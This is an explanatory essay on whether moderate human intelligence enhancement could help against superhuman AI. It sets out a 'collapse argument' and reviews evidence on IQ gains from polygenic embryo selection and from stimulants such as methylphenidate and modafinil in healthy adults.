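# Whether Moderate Human Enhancement Could Matter Against Superhuman AI

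## Moderate enhancement, the human range and the argument that small gains are useless

Human enhancement means raising a healthy person's abilities above what they would otherwise have been. Parents who choose among embryos, students who take stimulants before an exam and adults who train their memory on a computer are all attempting it, with mixed results. AI systems now outperform the best people at some intellectual work, and some writers on AI risk ask whether abler humans would make such systems less dangerous. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt (2025), expects that amplifying human intelligence would lower the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. One objection is that the available gains are far too small to matter against a machine. Whether it holds depends on what counts as small and on what the abler people are supposed to do.

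### Moderate and radical enhancement

Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, defines enhancement as any technological intervention that increases a capacity that disease or injury has not impaired, whether or not the result exceeds the normal range for the species. Giving a stimulant to a healthy, well-rested student is therefore enhancement, whereas treating an illness is therapy. He admits that the distinction is untidy. Vaccination is hard to classify, and some biologists regard ageing as a disease, which would make life extension a therapy. His definition also covers only technology, but schooling and mental training have the same aim, so they should count when the question is how much abler people can become. Embryo selection is hard to fit under the definition because it alters nobody. The parents have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had, and the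 "gain" is the expected difference between the two.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement, and his way of distinguishing them has become standard. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), as quoted by Blackford, moderate enhancement raises an important ability to a level "within or close to" what people can reach today. Radical enhancement takes it to levels that "greatly exceed" anything people can reach today. An earlier book by Agar illustrated the dividing line with Albert Einstein for intellect, the sprinter Usain Bolt for speed and Jeanne Calment (1875–1997) for lifespan. Genetic modification that made someone as good as today's elite athletes would be moderate. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of his radical cases, including running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years and having an intellect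 a thousand times faster and more creative than that of anyone now living. Agar objects to these because of what people would lose by them.

Agar accepts that the boundary is vague. Blackford's example of a borderline case is a sprinter who, with the help of a drug, runs 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, somewhat faster than Bolt ever did. A runner with implants who accelerates like a cheetah would not be a borderline case.

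Agar sorts enhancements by the level a person reaches, while others sort them by the size of the gain. The online essay *Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* calls a method weak if it adds less than one standard deviation of intelligence, medium if it adds between 1 and 2.5, and strong if it adds more. Its author admits these cut-offs are arbitrary. The two schemes can classify the same enhancement differently, as the IQ scale shows.

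### What an IQ point measures

An IQ test includes tasks such as defining words, completing patterns and holding numbers in mind, and combines the results into one score. Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues (1996) explained in *Intelligence*, a report for the American Psychological Association, that test-makers conventionally convert the scores to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. A person's distance from the mean in standard deviations is (IQ − 100) / 15, so an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, or +3 SD.

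Scores roughly follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve. On that curve people thin out slowly near the middle and then very fast:

| Distance above the mean | IQ | One person in about | Expected among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 115 | 6 | 1.3 billion |
| +2 SD | 130 | 44 | 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 3.5 million | 2,300 |
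| +6 SD | 190 | 1 billion | 8 |

Each row gives the share of people at or above that score. A fifteen-point increase makes a score about 17 times rarer between +2 and +3 SD, and about 290 times rarer between +5 and +6 SD.

The figures in the lower rows of the table are calculated from the normal curve, not observed. Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025) reports that the current edition of the Wechsler scale, a leading IQ test for adults, was standardised on 2,020 people. In a group of that size, the curve predicts about three people above 145 and most likely nobody above 160, which is also where most tests stop. An IQ of 190 corresponds to one person in a billion, if the curve holds that far out.

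The second limit, which matters more when the comparison includes machines, is that IQ only ranks a person among others of the same age. Fifteen points do not stand for a fixed amount of thinking power. Neisser and colleagues reported that average performance had risen by more than 15 points in fifty years, a rise known as the Flynn effect, yet the mean is still 100 because test-makers reset it with each new edition. So we can tell from the scores that someone at 160 is rarer than someone at 145, but not how many more problems that person will solve, and the scale has no natural place for an AI.

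Standard IQ tests also do not measure some abilities, including creativity, wisdom, practical sense and social sensitivity, according to Neisser and colleagues. The scores predict occupational status, and they predict school grades moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.5. But one study that Neisser and colleagues described found that the most skilled bettors at a harness-racing track reasoned with as many as seven interacting variables, and that their skill was not correlated with their IQ.

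Research on bias gives less reason to hope that cleverer people will make wiser decisions about AI. Halpern and Dunn (2021), in *Critical Thinking*, reviewed experiments in which people of high cognitive ability were as likely as others to endorse positions that suited their biases, and as likely to prefer a one-sided argument to a balanced one. In a study they cite of 244 students and other adults, a test of critical thinking predicted events in people's lives better than an intelligence test did. Halpern has designed a critical-thinking test, so she has some stake in this contrast, but others draw it too. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, intelligence and thinking dispositions both help people avoid the standard errors of reasoning, and rationality is a broader concept than intelligence. An intervention could raise IQ without changing those dispositions or,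 in principle, improve them in ways an IQ test would not detect.

### Two ways of staying within the human range

The human range is the spread of ability among people past and present, up to the most able known. Agar's phrase "within or close to" covers two rather different projects.

One of them lifts ordinary people towards levels that others already reach. Because the bell curve falls so steeply at high scores, even a small gain can greatly increase the number of people at those levels. *Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* works through a case in which a random tenth of the population uses a method that adds half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. Users who would otherwise have scored 152.5 now reach 160, which makes scores of 160 or above about seven times as common among users and about 1.6 times as common in the whole population. This assumes that the method works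 as well on the very able as on everyone else, and that they take it up at the same rate. The essay compares this with a method that adds three standard deviations but reaches only one person in a hundred, which would multiply the number of people at 160 or above by about 50.

The other project is to move people already at the top slightly past the human record. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, have something like this in mind. On the book's website, under *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they imagine researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who might learn to notice and correct their own reasoning errors. They describe this enhancement as modest. In Agar's terms it lies in the grey area, depending on how large the steps are.

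Suppose a future treatment adds 40 points to anyone's IQ. A woman with an IQ of 100 rises to 140, which about one person in 260 reaches without treatment. She will meet plenty of others like her at a good university, and her enhancement is plainly moderate. A man who starts at 175 rises to 215. On the normal curve, that is roughly one person in 110 trillion, or about a thousand times as many people as have ever lived. The treatment has taken him out of the human range, at least if the curve means anything at that level. The essay's cut-offs, however, would class the gain as strong in both cases, since 40 points is about 2.7 standard deviations.

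So a "strong" method can deliver moderate enhancement, and most people who used one would stay within the human range. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of people seven standard deviations above the mean, which is well outside that range.

There is a separate dispute over whether the most able few matter more than a broad rise in ability. The essay on weak methods claims that raising a person's IQ from 130 to 160 benefits the world much more than raising one from 100 to 130, but it marks the claim as still needing a citation.

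### Superhuman AI and four jobs for abler people

A superhuman AI outperforms the best humans, either in one domain or in nearly all of them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. Writers on AI risk mostly worry about the broad kind, which they call superintelligence. They use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system with roughly the breadth of a human mind, and many expect superintelligence to follow it quickly. Alignment is the task of making an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend.

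When people ask whether enhancement would "matter" against such systems, they may have any of four jobs in mind.

They may mean competing, that is, doing the same work as the AI about as well and as fast, so that humans keep their place in the economy or in a conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares flatly reject this idea in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page on their book's website. They compare it to outfitting a horse with 1908 technology to race a Model T Ford. A mechanical horse as fast as a car may be possible in principle, but nobody was going to build one before the car or at around the same time.

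Checking, usually called oversight, is a different kind of work, in which people examine what an AI does or produces so they can approve, correct or stop it. The difference in ability between the overseer and the system is called the capability gap. An overseer can judge work without having to produce it, but judging can still be hard. Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers currently cannot tell whether an AI's own proposal for solving alignment is safe.

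A third possibility is that more capable people solve alignment themselves, before superhuman AI exists. They would then need to be capable enough to solve the problem in time, not to match the AI. Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, thought that enhanced humans could keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, so any benefit would have to come mainly from better decisions at the start, such as successfully aligning the early systems. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that enhanced people will solve alignment, provided that AI development stops in the meantime. They compare present-day researchers to alchemists and object that feeling sure of a solution is poor evidence of having one.

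The last task is governing, which means deciding through laws, treaties and budgets what AI developers may build and how fast. Most of the difficulty lies in dealing with other people, and IQ tests may not measure the abilities that help. Shulman's one suggestion of this sort has little to do with intelligence. He wondered whether brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, might let American and Chinese leaders verify that each was telling the truth about an AGI treaty.

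### The collapse argument

The reply that small gains cannot matter can be spelled out step by step as an argument. It could be called the collapse argument, because it rules out the middle option, moderate enhancement, and leaves only the two extremes.

1. The gains in ability available from moderate enhancement are small.
2. AI's lead over humans is far larger than those gains, or soon will be, and it is growing.
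3. The gains come too late, because AI will have pulled ahead before the enhanced people can do useful work.
4. Human ability protects people from AI only if it nearly matches the AI's.

Therefore moderate enhancement is useless against superhuman AI, and the choice is between radical enhancement and none.

Most of these steps have defenders. According to the essay on weak methods, no current method realistically adds even half a standard deviation on average, though embryo selection comes close. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if a person could download experience from the internet and run ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster on a million machines. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that a child enhanced today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, while AGI might arrive within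 15. Shulman agrees that genetic methods would take decades to have an effect.

Explicit defenses of the fourth premise are harder to find. People tend to assume it when they use the phrase "keep up". Shulman, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that enhanced humans cannot keep up, yet they think enhancement could help in some other way.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. Trials and genetic studies can measure the gains from enhancement. AI's lead can also be measured task by task, although IQ is not a common scale for comparing that lead with a human gain. The claim that enhancement would come too late is a forecast that compares two dates, and it may be true of embryo selection but false of a pill that works within an hour.

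Premise 4 is mainly a conceptual claim about what protection consists in, so no measurement can settle it until someone specifies the task that protection involves. If the task is competing with AI, the premise is nearly true by definition. If the task is checking AI's work, experimenters can test the premise by giving people work from a system more capable than they are and counting the errors they catch. The argument needs this premise because the other three establish only that enhanced people will be fewer, later and less able than one would like, which isn't enough to show that moderate enhancement is useless.

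## How much intelligence embryo selection could add

The collapse argument starts from the claim that the available gains are small. Embryo selection is a good first test of that claim because companies already sell it and a short formula gives the expected gain. Herasight, an American company that ranks embryos by predicted IQ, advertises 6 to 9 extra points, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. A typical couple would probably get 1 to 3 points.

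### From embryos to a ranking

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) begins with weeks of hormone treatment that makes a woman's ovaries ripen many eggs at once. A doctor removes the eggs in a minor operation, and laboratory staff fertilise them. Technicians then take a few cells, often five to ten, from the part of each embryo that would become the placenta. At Herasight's laboratory in North Carolina, staff extract DNA from these cells and from the parents' blood or saliva, copy it millions of times and read it with sequencing machines, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

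Software then uses each embryo's DNA to calculate polygenic scores, one for each disease or trait. To build a score, researchers use DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each genetic variant is associated with a higher or lower result. The score is the sum of an embryo's variants, weighted by those estimates. For intelligence, thousands of variants each contribute a very small amount. The parents receive a report comparing their embryos and choose which one the doctor should transfer to the womb.

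Clinics have tested embryos for chromosomal disorders and single-gene diseases since the 1990s. The first child known to have been chosen by a polygenic score was born in 2020. Her parents had four embryos and wanted the one with the best odds of avoiding heart disease, diabetes and cancer, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The first child selected as an embryo* (2021). She is now six, so researchers can't yet check the predictions against adults who were selected this way. All the estimates below come from people conceived naturally.

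### Working out the expected gain

The gain is the difference between the expected IQ of the embryo that parents choose for its score and that of one picked at random:

gain in IQ points = 15 × r × k(n) ÷ √2

Here n is the number of embryos, and k(n) is the average value of the largest of n numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one embryo there is no choice, so k is 0. It is 1.16 for 5 embryos, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, and 100 embryos would bring k only to about 2.5.

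We divide by √2 because the embryos are siblings, so their polygenic scores have only about half the variance found in the population. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so theirs is about 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of the population's. The best of ten embryos therefore scores about 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 population standard deviations above the family average.

If two siblings differ by one standard deviation on the score, they differ in ability by r standard deviations on average. With r at 0.45, the highest-scoring of ten embryos has an expected advantage in ability of 1.09 × 0.45 = 0.49 standard deviations, or 7.3 IQ points at 15 points per standard deviation.

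| Embryos | k(n) | Gain if r = 0.45 | Gain if r = 0.355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

The last column uses the association that researchers found before they corrected for errors in the intelligence test.

Sellers sometimes quote twice the expected gain by comparing the best embryo with the worst. In RiotIQ's podcast interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Herasight's research director, Jonathan Anomaly, says this difference is about 15 points for ten embryos, and adds that the advantage over a random embryo is about 7.5. The first figure is double the second because the worst embryo is on average as far below the family mean as the best is above it. The second figure measures the gain from selection, since a couple who didn't select would not deliberately choose the worst embryo.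 Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that Nucleus, a rival company, projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that also compares best with worst, the gain is about 7 points.

These are averages, and results will vary widely between families. The IQs of full siblings vary with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, and a score with r at 0.45 predicts only a fifth of that variance. A child chosen as the best of five would have roughly a one in three chance of scoring below a sibling conceived without selection. The formula also slightly overestimates the gain, because people tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, which makes their embryos more alike, relative to the population, than the formula assumes.

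### Where the figure of 0.45 comes from

The main evidence comes from Tobias Wolfram and colleagues at Herasight, who first circulated it as *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. A journal published a revised version in 2026, and that version's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*.

Wolfram and colleagues built their score mainly from UK Biobank, a collection of DNA and health data from British volunteers, and added published results on related traits. They left out all the siblings in the collection when building the score. Then, among the 4,642 sibling pairs who had taken a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, they checked whether the sibling with the higher genetic score also did better on the test. This is the right comparison for embryo selection because a couple's embryos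 are related in the same way as grown siblings.

Among unrelated people, the association was 0.406, so the score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in test results. Earlier scores had explained at most about 10 per cent. Between siblings, the association was 0.355, or 88 per cent as strong. The team repeated the analysis with 736 sibling pairs aged nine and ten from ABCD, an American study of child development, who had taken a longer set of tests. In that analysis, the association was 0.380 among unrelated people and 0.363 between siblings.

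The team got from 0.355 to 0.45 by correcting for random error in the test scores. The British test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their results correlate at only about 0.61, which is called the test's reliability. Random error makes any real association look weaker, so the standard correction divides the measured correlation by the square root of the reliability: 0.355 ÷ √0.607 = 0.456. The same correction raises the American figure to 0.408, and the weighted average of the two is 0.448.

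The correction assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to a person's genes. Reading the result as a gain in intelligence also requires assuming that the test consistently measures general intelligence. A quiz on words and numbers might instead give consistent results because it measures a narrow skill, in which case 0.456 would apply only to that skill. Wolfram and colleagues checked this by estimating the general ability behind eight different UK Biobank tests, and found a within-family association of 0.439. This is close enough to 0.456 that the correction looks reasonable. The average gain should therefore be near the higher figures in the table on a long, careful IQ test, and closer to the lower ones on a five-minute quiz.

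The score works less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe, because most of the data behind it come from people of European descent. In the American sample it kept 89 per cent of its strength among Hispanic children, 66 per cent among African American children and 59 per cent among East Asian children, though the last group had only 136 children. An African American couple with five embryos could expect between 3 and 4 points, compared with 5.5 for a white couple.

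All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it, and the company paid for the study. They kept the exact recipe for the score secret because the company sells it. All three reviewers asked for the full details. Two later accepted the refusal, and the third recommended rejecting the paper. The editors published it with a note that outsiders cannot verify how much variance the score predicts.

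The paper replies that anyone with access to the two collections can repeat its validation methods. The team also built a second score from published research and reports that it, too, lost little of its predictive strength when used to compare siblings. This supports the paper's general claim about siblings but can't confirm the 0.45, which is the figure for the secret score.

### When half the prediction disappears

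Yujing Lin and colleagues at King's College London found a much larger loss of predictive power within families. They studied 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996, who took tests at several ages from 7 to 25. At 25, a polygenic score for intelligence had an association of 0.30 with general ability among unrelated people, but only 0.15 between twins. In childhood the figures were 0.20 and 0.12.

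About half of the prediction, then, reflected differences between families, as Lin (2026) explains in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*. Parents who carry variants linked to school success also tend to have more education and money. Their children inherit the variants and grow up with the advantages, and a score picks up both. That helps a researcher predict which of two unrelated children will struggle at school, and Lin objects to calling it a bias. But all of one couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, and Lin says the within-family figure is the relevant one for embryo selection.

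With r at 0.15, choosing among ten embryos would add 2.4 points. This does not show that Herasight's customers gain so little, because Lin's team used an older and weaker score. Wolfram and colleagues measured their association between siblings, so their figure of 0.355 already excludes whatever disappears within families. It is unclear why the association kept 88 per cent of its strength within families in Wolfram's study but about half in Lin's.

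Wolfram and colleagues mention the discrepancy without explaining it. The age of the score probably doesn't fully explain it, since their second score drew on the same 2018 research as the one Lin's team used. Differences between the samples may matter more. UK Biobank volunteers are better educated than average, which could shrink the differences between families, whereas Lin's twins represent the British population of their age well. But the American children also came from a broad sample, and the loss there was even smaller, though with so few pairs the true figure could be as high as 30 per cent. Testing Herasight's score on Lin's twins would help explain the discrepancy, but the company would have to share the score or run the test itself.

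### Gusev's objections and the replies

Before the Herasight study appeared, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argued that the gains would stay small however good the scores became. His article in The Infinitesimal, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, starts from a large sibling study, which estimated that common genetic variants together explain 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. The correlation r between IQ and a score built from those variants can therefore be at most √0.14, or 0.37, so choosing among ten embryos would add at most about 6 points. The best score available when he wrote explained 4.9 per cent of the variance and would have added about 3.5 points.

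Squaring Herasight's uncorrected result of 0.355 gives 12.6 per cent, just under this ceiling of 14 per cent. The corrected 0.45 gives about 20 per cent, well above it. But the ceiling also came from imperfect tests. If they were as unreliable as the UK Biobank quiz, correcting for this would raise the ceiling to about 23 per cent. So Gusev's 6 points and Herasight's 7.5 are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, and much of the difference comes from how they treat test error.

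Gusev also compares the 6-point gain with the 8 points by which a person's scores typically differ when they take a test twice, a month apart. The comparison shows that parents could not see the gain in their own child. It is less relevant to a large group, because retest differences go up as often as down and cancel out, while a gain from selection would remain in the average.

Some of Gusev's doubts concern the other traits that accompany a high score. Genetic variants associated with higher IQ are also weakly associated with autism, anorexia and lower conscientiousness. He calculates that choosing the embryo with the highest score for educational attainment out of ten could raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. He also cites studies in which certain variants seemed to raise a child's ability when the child carried them but lower it when the parents did. He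 interprets this as a sign that the scores contain distortions nobody understands, rather than as a literal effect.

Wolfram and colleagues looked for such side effects in more than 5,000 American children. Those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and fewer psychotic-like experiences, and there was no significant link with autistic traits. This part of the study compared children from different families, so advantages at home may explain some of the results, and nine-year-olds are too young to show most cases of bipolar disorder. Within British families, siblings with higher scores had more education and higher household incomes but were no happier. Astral Codex Ten argues that parents whose child turns out clever by luck don't grieve over a slightly higher risk of anorexia, so parents who chose a child for cleverness have little reason to grieve either.

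Alex Young, a geneticist who works with Herasight, said in Manifold's *Embryo Selection and Frontier Genomics with Dr. Alex Young* that academic papers from around 2018 and 2019 had been too pessimistic, because scores were bound to improve as datasets grew. The company's figures support him. The uncorrected share of variance between siblings explained by the best score rose from about 5 per cent to nearly 13 per cent.

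### Why older estimates were higher

In 2014 Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. No useful genetic score for intelligence existed yet, so they assumed a very good one that would capture half of all variance in IQ, which implies a correlation of 0.71 between the score and IQ.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by Gwern, extended their work with data from 2016 and 2017. By then, studies of unrelated people suggested that common variants explained about 33 per cent of the variance in test scores, which put the ceiling on the gain from selecting among ten embryos at 9 IQ points. The best genetic predictor available in 2016 would have added about 3. Gusev's lower ceiling is based on studies of siblings, which exclude the effects of advantages that families share.

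| Estimate | Variance explained | r | Best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, ceiling | 50% | 0.71 | 11.5 |
| Gwern, ceiling | 33% | 0.57 | 9 |
| Herasight, corrected for test error | 20% | 0.45 | 7.3 |
| Gusev, ceiling | 14% | 0.37 | 6 |
| Herasight, uncorrected | 13% | 0.355 | 5.8 |
| Gusev, best score when he wrote | 5% | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, at age 25 | 2% | 0.15 | 2.4 |

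Better data could raise the Herasight figure. Wolfram and colleagues think common variants may explain more than 35 per cent of the variance in ability once researchers correct for test error. A score that captured all of that variance would yield nearly 10 points from ten embryos. For much larger gains, parents would need hundreds of embryos, or methods that no clinic offers, such as repeated selection and gene editing.

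### What a couple would actually get

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined 1,722 embryos from 310 rounds of testing, an average of 5.6 per round, and these were the patients with the best prospects. Anomaly says many of the people he deals with have about four. With four embryos and r at 0.45, the formula gives a gain of 4.9 IQ points.

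The estimate of 5.5 points also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, and many do not. Suppose a couple has five embryos, and each transfer has an even chance of leading to a birth. They transfer the highest-scoring embryo first and move down the ranking until one succeeds. The second embryo's expected score is less than half as far above the family average as the first's, and the third's equals the average. Among such couples who have a child, the mean gain is 3.1 points.

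Gwern's model starts earlier, with the eggs, and subtracts losses to chromosomal abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. Using data from two groups of IVF patients, it gives gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points, compared with the 3 points expected from ten embryos in 2016. The r of today's score is about 2.4 times as high, and the gain is proportional to r, so the same patients could now expect roughly 1 to 1.7 points. Young women who undergo IVF only to select embryos would lose fewer of them and gain more.

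Parents also care about things other than intelligence. Christian Ward, a tax accountant in Las Vegas who has type 1 diabetes, told NPR that he and his wife signed up with Nucleus mainly to reduce the chance of passing it on. Anomaly says that even among Herasight's early customers from the technology industry, he doesn't know of one who chose on IQ alone. One of the keenest, a trainee surgeon, also had type 1 diabetes. Her embryo with the highest predicted IQ had the highest predicted risk of the disease, and she chose a different one. Another couple rejected one of their top embryos because it carried a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer.

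If parents give equal weight to intelligence and to an unrelated measure of health, the expected gain in each is 71 per cent of what they would get by selecting for it alone. For the couple with five embryos and uncertain transfers, this reduces the expected IQ gain from 3.1 points to 2.2.

So the first premise of the collapse argument holds for embryo selection as couples can use it now. A favoured few might gain up to half a standard deviation in intelligence, but most would gain a fifth of one or less. The gain would also come some twenty years later, when the child has grown up.

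### How many children

The companies told NPR in May 2026 that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens of babies, possibly hundreds, had been born as a result. These figures cover all polygenic screening, including by companies such as Orchid that predict only disease, so the number of children whose parents gave any weight to predicted intelligence must be smaller. Herasight said in an undated reply to a reader of its blog that it had had about 80 customers so far.

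By comparison, more than 100,000 American babies were born through IVF in 2024, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM). Even 500 screened babies since 2020 would equal one in 200 of that year's IVF births. IVF accounts for only 2 to 3 per cent of births in the United States. Some fertile couples now choose IVF just to screen their embryos, but Axios (2025) reported that they still made up a small share of the total.

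Price and doctors' reluctance are two obstacles to embryo selection. Screening can cost as much as $50,000, and a round of IVF adds about $15,000 in the United States. ASRM (2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, and its ethics committee wrote in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that nobody should use it to select non-medical traits. In *Survey of U.S. reproductive medicine clinicians’ attitudes on polygenic embryo screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2025) found that 12 per cent of 152 American fertility specialists approved of polygenic screening, 46 per cent disapproved and the rest were unsure.

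Companies still sell embryo selection for intelligence. The United States has no specific rules on the practice, while Britain, Germany and France ban it but leave loopholes, according to *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026). In December 2026, Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions, CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

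## What drugs, schooling and training add in adults and children

Drugs, schooling and training can help people who are already alive, unlike embryo selection, and a stimulant takes effect within two hours. These methods are also easier to test. For example, researchers can give one group a drug and another a placebo, then compare their scores the same afternoon.

### Stimulants in healthy adults

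Most of the research is on three prescription drugs. Doctors use methylphenidate (Ritalin) and d-amphetamine to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil to keep people with the sleep disorder narcolepsy awake. All three affect dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers involved in motivation and alertness. Some students and office workers without any disorder take them to try to work better.

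Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy people who had slept normally. The volunteers were mostly in their twenties, and in most studies they were tested 90 to 150 minutes after a single dose. To combine results from different tests, the team converted each one into a standardised effect, which is the average score on the drug minus the average on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

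| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | 95% confidence interval | Where it reliably helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating what one holds in memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), self-control (0.27) |
| d-Amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | Nowhere |

With an effect size of 0.21, the average person on methylphenidate outscores about 58 per cent of people on placebo, compared with 50 per cent if the drug had no effect. The real figure may be lower, because Roberts and colleagues could not extract usable numbers from 22 further papers, many of which reported no effect. They also expect the gains to be short-lived, and they had no data on healthy people who take the drugs for months.

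They conclude that d-amphetamine does not improve cognition and that researchers can probably drop it, though their numbers are less clear. The average effect is the same as for methylphenidate, but results vary so much between studies that the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly moderate. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and mental control. But that trial was designed to detect medium effects and could have missed a small one.

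Tests of recall and attention also differ from the work that people want to do better. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 healthy students 35 minutes to study four short texts and examined them a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, differences that could easily arise by chance.

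The paper's title overstates its finding, though. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 400 students per group. Methylphenidate evidently does not improve exam results dramatically, but it might still help a little.

### Why an effect size is not a number of IQ points

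The 0.21 for methylphenidate is an average over separate tests of attention, memory and self-control, while an IQ score combines many tests that overlap only partly. Multiplying 0.21 by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, therefore doesn't establish that the drug adds about three IQ points, which would be about as much as embryo selection adds for a typical couple.

Suppose an IQ test consists of ten subtests that correlate with one another at 0.5. A drug raises scores on one of them, a test of sustained attention, by 0.42 standard deviations and leaves the other nine unchanged. The total score rises by less than 0.06 of its own standard deviation, or slightly under one IQ point. Even that point would not have its usual meaning, because people who score higher without a drug tend to do better on all ten subtests and on many other tasks, while this drug improves only sustained attention.

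The standard deviation also depends on who takes part. University students' scores vary less than those of the general population, so dividing the same improvement by their smaller standard deviation makes it look larger.

### More effort, worse choices

Many everyday problems, such as planning a delivery route, require searching through a large number of combinations. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested all three drugs on one such task, the knapsack problem. The solver sees several items, each with a weight and a value, and must find the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. An obvious method is to start with the items that have the most value per kilogram, but it often fails. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $7 each. The obvious method takes the $9 item and then has no room for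 either of the others. The two $7 items fit exactly and are worth $14 together.

Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 visited the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they took a capsule of methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil or placebo, without knowing which. After 90 minutes they attempted eight knapsack problems, twice each. Each problem had 10 or 12 items, and each attempt had a four-minute limit. The screen showed the running weight and value, so they did not have to do sums in their heads. The software recorded every item they added or removed.

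The drugs made people try harder. After taking methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Methylphenidate and d-amphetamine each added six or seven moves per attempt, while the increases on modafinil were too small to distinguish from chance.

Despite the extra work, people found the best combination about half the time, with no significant difference between the drugs and placebo, and the knapsacks they submitted on the drugs were worth slightly less. The value they gained per move fell on all three drugs, by about as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. On the drugs, people's first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests that they chose less systematically and then spent longer rearranging.

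Bowman and colleagues also found that the drugs partly reversed the participants' ranking. People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and those below average tended to rise above it. The correlation between results on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for d-amphetamine. If the drugs had only added noise, these correlations would have moved towards zero without becoming negative.

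This part of the result needs a larger replication. It depends on estimates for only 40 individuals. Also, the people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on d-amphetamine, which is odd because the two drugs act in similar ways. If the reversal is real, giving stimulants to leading researchers would be a mistake, because they would have the most to lose. Standard tests might not reveal the problem, because the drugs' effects on participants' reaction time, planning and memory scores did not predict their effects on the knapsack task.

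### Raising the peak or reaching it more often

People rarely work at their best. A mathematician who proves hard theorems on a good morning may manage only routine work after a bad night. An intervention could raise her peak, so that she solves problems that were too hard for her even on good mornings, or it could help her reach her existing peak more often.

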